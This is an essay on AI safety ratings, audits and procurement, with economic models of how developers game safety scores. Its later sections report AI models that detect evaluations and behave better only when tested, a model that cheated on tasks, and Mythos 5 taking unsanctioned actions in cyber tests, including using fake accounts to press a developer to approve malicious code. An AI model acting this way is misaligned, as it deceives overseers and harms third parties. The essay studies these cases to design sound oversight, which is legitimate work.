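The legislature still has to act on these proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The proposed Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The bill's effect will depend largely on who chooses those auditors.

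### Which risks to the public each scheme covers

SB 813 lets an IVO examine almost any risk, but only if a developer asks. The other schemes vary more.

| Risk to the public | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Frontier AI auditing | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Procedures only | Tests of the agent | Yes | Yes, by the developer's own standard |
| Hacking directed by a criminal | Procedures only | Tests of the agent | Yes | Mostly not |
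| Loss of control inside the developer | Procedures, if in scope | No | Yes | Yes, by the developer's own standard |
| Self-harm or addiction among users | Procedures only | Partly | Yes | No |

The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk too narrowly to cover some serious harms. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so a chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate suicides would not count. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition also excludes a criminal hacking a hospital with a model he directs at each step. The audit requirement exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, even though a small company can train or release a dangerous model.

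AIUC-1 has nearly the opposite limits. It covers everyday failures of a finished product, and small companies can use it. But a tester who attacks a customer-service agent doesn't learn whether the developer of the underlying model protects that model from theft.

Frontier AI auditing has the widest coverage, but no law requires it in full. Even AAL-4 would not rule out deception by the model, one of the hardest risks, because it only rules out deception by the company. A developer may not know that its model has a hidden objective, and would then tell the auditor in good faith that it has none.

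Governments could secure some of this coverage through purchasing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require audits when they buy AI, with especially strict requirements for fields such as health and defence. A ministry could ask for an AAL-2 audit that covered weapons misuse and theft of the model, and reject bidders with bad findings. Asking for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be much easier, since most large suppliers can provide one the same day, but those suppliers could then win the contract without doing any new safety work.

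## How sellers respond to being scored

A developer that wants a better safety score can make its products safer or find a cheaper way to raise the score. Whether a bigger reward for good scores leads to more safety work depends on the score. If the score is easy to game, a bigger reward can lead the developer to do less safety work than before.

### A model of real and cosmetic work

The idea comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies workers with several tasks. Its model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. For example, a teacher paid by test results may drill pupils for the test and neglect what it doesn't cover.

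A developer with a safety score is in a similar position. Suppose it chooses to do *e* units of real safety work, such as strengthening a safeguard, and *g* units of cosmetic work, such as training its model to refuse the exact questions on a known test. Each unit of real work adds *a* points to the score and each unit of cosmetic work adds *b*, so the score is *ae* + *bg*. Each point earns the developer *P* in extra business. Real work also earns *m* per unit for reasons unrelated to the score, such as fewer lawsuits.

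Both kinds of work get more expensive as the developer does more of them, at a total cost of *e*²/2 and *g*²/2. They also compete for the same staff, which adds a cost of *keg*. The developer therefore maximises

*P*(*ae* + *bg*) + *me* − *e*²/2 − *g*²/2 − *keg*

where neither *e* nor *g* can be below zero.

A little more real work earns *Pa* + *m* per unit and costs *e* + *kg*. A little more cosmetic work earns *Pb* per unit and costs *g* + *ke*. The developer keeps adding work until the cost catches up with the gain:

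*e* = *Pa* + *m* − *kg*

*g* = *Pb* − *ke* (or 0, if this is negative)

When both amounts are positive, solving the two equations gives

*e* = (*m* + *P*(*a* − *kb*)) / (1 − *k*²)

*g* = (*P*(*b* − *ka*) − *km*) / (1 − *k*²)

Now take a score that is easy to game, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.8, and let *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5.

| Reward per point (*P*) | Real work (*e*) | Cosmetic work (*g*) | Score |
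|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.48 |

When nobody rewards the score, the developer still does one unit of real work for its own reasons. A small reward adds to this, and real work peaks at 1.23 when the reward, *P*, is about 0.77. Above that level, cosmetic work becomes worthwhile and draws staff away from real work. When *P* reaches 4, the developer does 20% less real work than with no reward, but its score is eight times as high, so a buyer who saw only the score would think the policy had succeeded.

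This happens because the formula for *e* multiplies *P* by *a* − *kb*, which here is 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. Once the developer does any cosmetic work, more demand lowers real work if *kb* is greater than *a*.

If *a* and *b* swap values, so that real work earns 0.8 points and cosmetic work 0.3, a reward of 4 per point leads to 4.2 units of real work and no cosmetic work. For the same price per point, the buyer gets more than five times as much safety work as with the bad score.

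A buyer whose only available score is a poor measure of safety does best to reward it only mildly, just as an employer with a poor measure of performance does best to pay a fixed wage. Disagreement among raters weakens the reward for a good score, so it would do less harm when the score is a poor measure.

These results depend on how much the two kinds of work compete. If cosmetic work took nothing from real work (*k* = 0), a reward of 4 would raise real work from 1 to 2.2 units, even with the bad score. In this example, demand backfires when *k* is above 0.375. A rich developer can hire people to write policies without reassigning its engineers, so *k* is probably low for paperwork. It is probably higher for tests, because training a model to pass a test uses the same researchers and computers as making it safer. Cosmetic work can even help, for instance when someone writing a policy to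 please a rater notices that nobody is in charge of a serious risk.

Economists have built similar models of ESG reporting. In *A theoretical framework for ESG reporting to investors* (Friedman, Heinle and Luneva), a manager who cares about the share price has reason both to do real ESG work and to greenwash. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) concludes that, under certain conditions, companies greenwash more as investors' taste for green companies grows, and less when investors penalise greenwashing. It also reports data that support the model.

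Although *a*, *b* and *k* don't appear in a company's accounts, researchers have studied thousands of companies to check whether pollution and other outcomes change when ratings do.

### Companies that cleaned up

Some companies respond to a bad rating with real work. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies whose environmental records an agency rated for investors. Many got their first rating because the agency had expanded its coverage, not because of anything they had done. This made it easier to separate the effect of the rating from other changes at the company.

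Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain.

Emissions are better evidence than a later rating would be, because a company can't lower them by filling in a questionnaire more carefully. They are still imperfect evidence because American plants report their own emissions to the government. A company might also get a poor rating after an unusually dirty year and then return to normal, which would look like a response to the rating.

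In later research described in Chicago Booth Review, Sharkey and Bromley found that rated companies cut toxic emissions more when more of their peers were rated too. This is encouraging for AI indexes, which cover most of the leading developers.

A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it the rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that companies cut their charitable giving by about 25% after the rating agency KLD began to identify them as generous. The researchers suspect that managers were wary of the extra attention and didn't want shareholders to think they were giving away too much money. These companies had given more than others for many years before the rating existed, so the drop was probably not just a return to normal after a few unusual years.

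Charity may be a special case, because some shareholders saw it as waste. But an AI developer with the top safety grade could have a similar worry if its customers associate safety with refusals and delays.

### Ratings that moved money but not much else

If ratings change behaviour because investors use them, companies should respond most to the rating that investors follow. American ESG funds follow MSCI's rating, which puts companies in seven categories from CCC to AAA. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's explained which shares these funds held.

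The 2023 version of *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* follows 3,665 listed American companies through 4,679 changes in their MSCI ratings between 2013 and 2020. It compares companies before and after each change with companies whose ratings stayed the same. The comparison works if both groups would have developed in the same way without the rating changes.

| | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
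|---|---|---|
| Share of the company owned by ESG funds, two years later | 13.1% lower | 17.1% higher |
| Largest effect on share returns | −3.78% after 19 months | +2.62% after 22 months |
| Investment in plant and equipment | No clear change | No clear change |
| Environmental and social practices | No clear change | No clear change |
| Governance practices | Improved | Got worse |

The funds responded to the ratings, but they were small. In September 2020 they managed $71 billion and owned 0.03% of the average company in the sample. In a company worth $10 billion, that is a $3 million stake. Reducing it by 13.1% means selling about $400,000 of stock, which is too little to persuade a chief executive to redesign a factory.

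The effect on the share price was far bigger. Over one year, a downgrade lowered returns by 2.37%, or $237 million at the same company. Other investors may have reacted too, or the bad news behind the downgrade may have hurt the shares by itself. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel think investors' preferences are the more likely explanation, because the price moved over many months and markets usually react to news faster.

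Even so, companies changed only their governance. The researchers speculate that they did so because governance reforms cost less and cause less controversy. A company can appoint an independent director in a few weeks, while cleaning up a steel plant takes years and a lot of money.

The governance result could partly reflect better descriptions of boards rather than better governance, because it relies on MSCI's own scores. Random error could also produce this pattern, because a company whose score is low by chance will usually score higher next time. But random error should have affected the environmental and social scores too, and those didn't move.

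Differences between the studies might explain why these findings are less hopeful than Chatterji and Toffel's. Chatterji and Toffel looked at companies that had just received their first rating, when a bad result is news. Most of the MSCI changes moved a company between categories on a scale it already knew. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* also cites work by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, who found that companies improved their environmental and social practices after bad press. Bad press, such as a story about a chemical spill, probably embarrasses managers more than a downgrade from BBB to BB.

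### Selling the dirty plants

A company can also improve its environmental record by selling its polluting plants. *Sustainability or Greenwashing?* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examined 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. It measured the pressure on each company with an index that included rating coverage, pension fund holdings, local politics and past environmental incidents. When pressure rose by one standard deviation, a company became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant. The same increase also led to some real effort, making a company between 9 and 31% more likely to close plants or work on reducing their pollution.

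The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many were the sellers' suppliers, customers or partners, so a seller could sell a plant and still have access to its output.

The researchers measured pollution using a government inventory of toxic releases from individual plants. Pollution at the plants that were sold followed the same path as at plants that weren't. Total pollution from all the sellers' and buyers' plants also did not fall after the sales. The researchers checked the total because companies might sell the plants they can't clean up and improve the ones they keep, or buyers might cut pollution at their other plants.

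The sellers' environmental ratings still rose by an average of 160%, and their overall ESG ratings by 103%. Percentages can exaggerate a change when the starting score is small, and an earlier manuscript, *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, puts the increases at 27% and 22% of a standard deviation. The chance that the Environmental Protection Agency would take action against a seller fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7%. Sellers also talked more about their environmental improvements on calls with investors.

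Duchin and colleagues interpret this as greenwashing. The sellers' motives are less certain than the results, since a company might sell a dirty plant to avoid lawsuits rather than to improve its rating. But most of the effects appeared only when companies sold polluting plants, not clean ones, so they are unlikely to result from large sales in general. The motive hardly matters to someone who relies on the ratings, because the ratings rose while total pollution stayed the same.

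The ratings failed here because they covered only the company's own operations. An AI developer could exploit a similar gap by licensing a risky model to a smaller company that no index covers, which would be cheaper than selling a chemical plant.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

A developer's safety scores can also rise without any effort to raise them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety tests measure anything other than a model's general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one ability score for each model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated its correlation with the models' results on each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer.

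| Test | What it examines | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
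| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general ability at least as closely as ordinary ability tests follow each other. A developer that trained a bigger model for commercial reasons could expect a better ETHICS score and present it as progress on safety.

The tests at the bottom of the table measure a model's behaviour, while ETHICS measures its moral knowledge. A model can identify flattery as wrong and still flatter. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a buyer who chose the most capable model would have ended up with a more sycophantic one. However, Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, because they found it hard to guess which tests would track capability without calculating the correlation.

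Even the choice of formula can change which model scores better. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But the second does better on the Brier score, a common measure, with about 0.09 against 0.21 (lower is better), because this measure also rewards being right. Among the language models in the study, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a purer measure of calibration.

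Google DeepMind reported its performance on one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety measure. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with models' ability, and BBQ included it mainly to check whether models could answer questions at all.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A hospital benefits when a chatbot repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. But a buyer who wants to create real demand for safer AI has reason to be wary of such a test. Developers already spend billions on making models more capable, so rewarding them for the side effects is unlikely to add any safety work.

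The exact correlations are out of date, since they come from models such as Llama 3, which newer models have far surpassed. But FAR.AI's 2026 attacks on four leading models, described earlier, suggest that general ability still doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

### Publishing the best of many results

Developers can also take a test many times and publish the result they like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It found that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

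Testing many versions and reporting only the best result can raise a developer's score through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score includes some random error, the best score will on average be too high by about two standard deviations of that error. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Picking the best of several designs is normal engineering, as long as the developer then sells the version it tested. Meta, however, submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation that differed from the one people could download.

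Chatbot Arena measures what users like, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between its scores and models' ability, so it is not much of a safety test. But a safety leaderboard that let developers withdraw bad results would have the same problem, and the stakes would be higher if a government contract depended on the ranking.

### Pledges that companies take back

Many AI ratings score what developers promise, and scoring promises has caused problems in ESG ratings too. Bams and van der Kroft (2023) found that companies with high ratings had often promised improvements that had still not appeared up to 15 years later. Investors who relied on the ratings held portfolios that were less sustainable than the market as a whole. A better rating also made it cheaper for a company to raise money, which gave companies a reason to promise more than they delivered.

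In July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". These companies still had the four highest grades in the index, so none of them fell below the other companies by retreating, and because all four retreated, none was at a disadvantage to the other three.

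When a company withdraws a public promise, employees, journalists and customers can no longer hold the company to it. But if the company was never going to keep the promise, the public loses little protection and gains a more honest description of what the company will do. Developers can also argue that if one of them paused alone, its customers would go to rivals that might be less careful.

Ratings and laws may also give developers conflicting incentives. SaferAI's rating rewards bold promises, while the fines in California and Illinois are a reason to promise less. A company with large contracts at stake and a small risk of fines would make the bold promise. As enforcement gets more serious, its lawyers will prefer vaguer wording. It's hard to say how much this contributed to the changes in 2026, because competition between developers was also getting fiercer.

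A company with a bad grade can also dispute the rating. Mistral, which got a failing grade and didn't answer the index's survey, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about buyers' safety, since a bank may well know better than Mistral which controls it needs, but it is weaker for public safety because a criminal who downloads the model won't add any controls.

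Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the index, said that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them had taken part, up from almost none at first. Tegmark has an obvious interest in the survey having an impact. Taking part does suggest that somebody at those companies cares about the grade, though answering a survey is not safety work.

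### Behaving well for the visitor

A rater who tests behaviour doesn't have to rely on promises, but the behaviour may change when the tester arrives. The factories in Gujarat could change theirs because they knew when the auditor was coming. Chinese manufacturers have the same opportunity when investors visit. Companies listed in Shenzhen must disclose such visits within two trading days. *Under the Spotlight* covers 30,948 visits to 2,366 sites between 2012 and 2019, and compares the dates with satellite measurements of air pollution at each site. The full title of the researchers' slides, *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), calls the companies' behaviour "strategic pollution suppression".

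With AI, the product itself may recognize that it is being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made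 the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A buyer would need to know both before adjusting the test results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of how much telling a model it is being tested could change its behaviour. The experiment gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it).

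Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of cases across a set of such tasks, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice estimates that it lies and overclaims about as often as Opus 5.5. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and few tasks. If they hold up, a buyer who compared the two models on the obvious tests would have paid for an improvement in honesty that mostly disappears in use.

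A developer can report misleading scores without being dishonest. Training that penalises cheating on recognisable tests may teach a model to be honest in general, or only when it recognises a test. The developer sees the same good scores in both cases and may sincerely believe them.

Models that believe they are being tested don't always behave better, as AISI discovered in July 2026. It had asked Mythos 5, an earlier model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to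 approve malicious code.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore can't dismiss a bad test result just because the model thought the situation was artificial.

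Newer models behaved better in this investigation. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. In terms of the economic model, both can see that the score went up, but they disagree about how much of the increase came from real work.

### When outside testing led to a fix

Outside testers have also helped developers repair their models' safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tries to break these safeguards and then works with the companies to strengthen them. One measure of progress is how long AISI's experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that in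 one comparison this time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

This is unusually good evidence of a real improvement, because it measures how well the safeguard resists attack rather than how well the developer describes it. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AISI. Developers have their own testers and their own reasons to stop jailbreaks, and there is no similar developer that AISI didn't test to compare them with. The government is also describing the success of its own institute. It acknowledges that AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

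Unlike most raters, AISI's testers could show a company exactly what had gone wrong. A developer that receives a working jailbreak knows what to fix and can try the same attack again afterwards, whereas it would have to guess how to raise a C+ for risk assessment to a B. The developer could still block only that one attack, so the testers need to come back with new ones.

A company can uncover a problem just by preparing records for an outside reviewer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit tester, its staff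 found a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. It might eventually have widened the search without METR, but the missing transcripts turned up after its own search had finished, because someone outside the company was going to read them.

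## Scoring designs that resist gaming

Developers will try to raise any score that wins contracts. A buyer can't stop them from trying, but it can make faking more expensive, make it more likely to be exposed, or reduce the benefit of a faked result. How much protection the buyer needs depends on how much the developer would save by faking.

### When faking stops paying

Suppose a contract is worth $10 million to a developer before the cost of meeting its safety requirement. Real compliance costs $3 million. The developer could instead fake compliance for $0.2 million, for instance by training the model to refuse only the questions on a known test. If the buyer finds out, the developer loses the whole contract.

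An honest developer earns 10 − 3 = 7. A developer that fakes compliance and has a chance *q* of exposure earns 10(1 − *q*) − 0.2 on average. These are equal when

*q* = (3 − 0.2) / 10 = 28%

Faking therefore pays only if the chance of exposure is below 28%. If an exposed developer must also pay a $10 million penalty, it has $20 million at stake, and the threshold falls to 2.8 / 20 = 14%. In the United States, the False Claims Act could provide such a penalty.

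Losing other customers can also act as a penalty. If a scandal would cost the developer $40 million in other business, the threshold without any fine is 2.8 / 50, or about 6%. Small developers with one big customer need closer monitoring than famous ones because they have less other business to lose.

Testers also make mistakes. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of failing a re-test through bad luck, honesty is worth less, so the chance of exposing a faker has to rise to 33%, or to 19% with the $10 million penalty. A large penalty makes these mistakes more expensive for honest bidders, and some may choose not to bid.

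### Less weight on what is easy to fake

A buyer can reduce the reward for faking by giving fewer marks to the indicators that sellers can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how far to go. Let *t* be a developer's true safety, *g* its skill at gaming, and *w* the weight that the buyer puts on an indicator. A higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile, so the buyer observes

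*x* = *t* + *wg*

The buyer's estimate of the developer's safety is *wx*, leaving out a constant. The error in this estimate is

*wx* − *t* = *w*²*g* − (1 − *w*)*t*

If *t* and *g* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

| Weight (*w*) | Error from discounting real differences, (1 − *w*)² | Error from gaming, *w*⁴ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
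| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A naive buyer would choose a weight of 1, because the indicator was perfectly accurate before anyone had a reason to game it. In this example, this weight is no better than ignoring the indicator. A buyer who notices the gaming and keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data will settle at 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59.

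A buyer will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Developers game less at that weight, so the indicator becomes more accurate, and a buyer looking at the new data would want to raise the weight to 0.74. Developers who expect this will go back to gaming. The buyer therefore has to commit to the lower weight, which it can do in a public tender by fixing the weights before bids arrive. Frankel and Kartik point out that competing buyers would struggle to keep the weight low, because each would gain by using the data fully.

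Gaming misleads the buyer in this model only because developers differ in how well they do it. If they all inflated the indicator by the same amount, the buyer could subtract that amount. So indicators deserve less weight when some developers can game them much better than others. The model assumes that skill at gaming is worthless to the buyer, and Frankel and Kartik note that their result can reverse if the buyer values that skill enough.

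*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the idea to scores with several indicators. Suppose two indicators are equally informative when nobody games them, so each would have a weight of 0.33. If developers' ability to game the second indicator varies twice as much as their ability to game the first, Ball's equations give a committed buyer weights of about 0.33 and 0.26.

A rater can also make the commitment on the buyer's behalf by publishing only a total score, because a buyer who never sees the separate indicators can't reweight them later. But the buyer also can't see whether a system with a good total has a weak safeguard, so for AI this solution may do more harm than the gaming it prevents.

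Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a similar approach in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for example, high earners. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to fake by offering participants randomly assigned rewards for changing it. Participants could easily send more texts, but found it harder to receive more. They could also change the average length of their calls more easily than how much the length varied. The researchers then built a scoring rule that allowed for these differences. When participants learned how the rules worked, a standard rule lost 23% of its performance and the new rule lost 9.3%.

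An AI rater could copy the first step by paying an independent team to raise a model's score as cheaply as possible without making the model safer. The rater could then put the least trust in the indicators that were cheapest to raise. It would have to repeat the exercise, because AI has made some kinds of faking, such as writing an impressive policy, much cheaper. Developers would also shift their efforts to the indicators that still carried a high weight. Phone users who stand to win a few dollars may also behave differently from companies with millions at stake.

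### A pass mark above the real standard

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a test for a buyer who only needs to know whether a product is good enough, when sellers can secretly falsify what the test measures. In the paper's model, falsifying costs more the further a seller moves its result from the truth, and the best test has a pass mark above the standard the buyer needs.

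Suppose a ministry needs a product that deserves at least 80 points out of 100, the contract is worth $10 million, and each faked point costs $1 million. If the pass mark is 80, a developer whose product deserves 75 will spend $5 million on faking and win the contract. If the pass mark is 90, even a developer whose product deserves 79 would have to spend $11 million, which is more than the contract is worth. A developer whose product deserves 85 will still spend $5 million to reach 90. Every product that passes is therefore good enough for the ministry, though some of the scores are inflated.

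As a side effect, a developer whose product deserves a score of 85 but who refuses to cheat will fail. The test also wastes money that good developers could have spent on safety.

The buyer may also be unable to raise the passing score far enough to deter faking. If the highest possible score is 85, the developer of a product that deserves 79 can spend $6 million on faking to win approval worth $10 million. To discourage this, the ministry would have to approve the product 40% of the time without any faking. Faking would then gain the developer only the other 60%, worth the same $6 million it costs. This is optimal in the model, but a minister would have trouble defending the random approval of chatbots known to be below standard.

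A buyer can do better if it can detect how much a seller has falsified, because it can then discount the result. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that this requires a test with more than two grades. Detection is most valuable when falsifying costs the seller little, and when falsifying costs nothing, a test without detection provides no useful information.

The main example is a car with a "defeat device", software that recognises an emissions test and cuts pollution only while the test lasts. A model that recognises safety tests can similarly behave more safely only during them, at little or no cost to its developer. Raising the pass mark would then achieve very little. The buyer would need to measure how much the model's behaviour depends on recognising the test, for instance by giving it the same task with and without signs of a test, as in the small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 described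 earlier. If the model did much worse without those signs, the buyer could mark it down.

### Secret weights and changing questions

Students who don't know what will be on an exam have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service exams in 1830, and critics of hospital and university rankings have since made it too. American law schools, for instance, knew exactly how *U.S. News* weighted its indicators. Some cut the number of full-time students to raise their typical entrance score, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment rate.

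Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied when it helps an employer to keep scoring weights secret. In their model, the employer wants a worker to do two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces fixed weights for the tasks, the worker concentrates on the easier one. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of weights and choose between them at random, revealing the choice only after the work is done.

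For AI, the two tasks might be resisting misuse and protecting data. The buyer gives one task 80% of the marks and the other 20%, and draws lots to decide which gets which only after the developers have submitted their products. A developer can do 5 units of work on each task, or 12 units on just the one it finds easier.

| | Easier task gets 80% | Easier task gets 20% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
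| 5 units on each task | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 units on the easier task | 9.6 | 2.4 | 6 |

A cautious developer may prefer a guaranteed 5 to a gamble that averages 6, but one that cares only about the average will still neglect the harder task. Ball likewise finds that random weights don't help against sellers who are indifferent to risk. Leading AI developers may be nearly indifferent to it, since most can afford to lose one contract.

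The buyer can make even these developers care about balance by adding a pass mark low enough for balanced work to reach. If the pass mark is 4, the balanced developer always qualifies and the lopsided one qualifies half the time. If it is 6, the balanced developer never qualifies, so the draw rewards gambling on lopsided work, which the buyer wanted to prevent.

Random weights can reduce gaming, but they also expose sellers to risk, and sellers may charge more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that an employer sometimes does better to announce the weights and tolerate some gaming.

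More generally, secrecy hides the rater's mistakes and unannounced changes, such as Refinitiv's revisions of its old ESG scores. It also leaves honest sellers unsure what to improve. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that in the Kenyan experiment, participants who knew little about the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Sellers may also work out the rule anyway, without the rater noticing.

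Most of these problems come from secrecy about the method, not the questions. A buyer could publish the subjects of its test, some sample questions, the pass mark and the possible weights. It could keep the real questions secret until it awarded the contract, then release them so that losing bidders could look for mistakes. The next tender would need new questions, which are expensive to write. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to read the questions as they arrive, so the buyer shouldn't count on any question staying secret after its first use.

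### Testing what customers actually receive

A developer might submit a version of its model with careful safeguards for assessment, then deliver a different one. The buyer can check by testing the product it receives, which the GSA clause allows American agencies to do. A field trial in Chile gives some idea of how such checks should work.

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the fisheries regulator to randomly vary inspections of street markets. They also sent surveyors posing as customers to try to buy hake.

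| Inspections | Change in share of stalls selling any hake, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable schedule | −19 percentage points |
| Predictable schedule | −6 points (could be chance) |
| Less frequent | −16 points |
| More frequent | −7 points (could be chance) |

Vendors who knew when the inspector would come could sell hake on other days. Frequent inspections may have worked less well than infrequent ones because vendors learned from them what inspectors overlooked, but the difference could be due to chance.

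The mystery shoppers found vendors evading the ban in ways that inspectors missed. Some hid the fish in a cooler behind the stall, and others put it on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 points, but sales of hake in any form fell by only 13, and this smaller drop could be due to chance. A regulator that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated its success.

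An AI buyer could covertly test a system by mixing test questions into everyday use at irregular times. Some tests should come from accounts the developer can't link to the buyer, because the developer could otherwise give the buyer's account stronger safeguards than everyone else's. Comparing the accounts would also show whether the public gets the same protection as the buyer. The contract should permit these tests, since a developer's normal terms may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards.

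Tests need to be large enough to distinguish between models with different failure rates. A model that answers 5% of dangerous requests has about a 12% chance of answering two or fewer in a test of 100, which could make it look like a model with a true rate of 2%. In a test of 500, its chance of answering 10 or fewer is below 0.1%.

Sellers also have to believe that the tests will happen. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, vendors update their estimate of the chance of an inspection after each period. Suppose a developer starts with an estimate of 30%, as if it had seen 3 tests in 10 years, and expects any test to expose faking. After one year without a test, its estimate falls to 3 / 11, or 27%, which is low enough to make faking profitable in the earlier example without a penalty. With the $10 million penalty, faking would become profitable after 12 years without a test.

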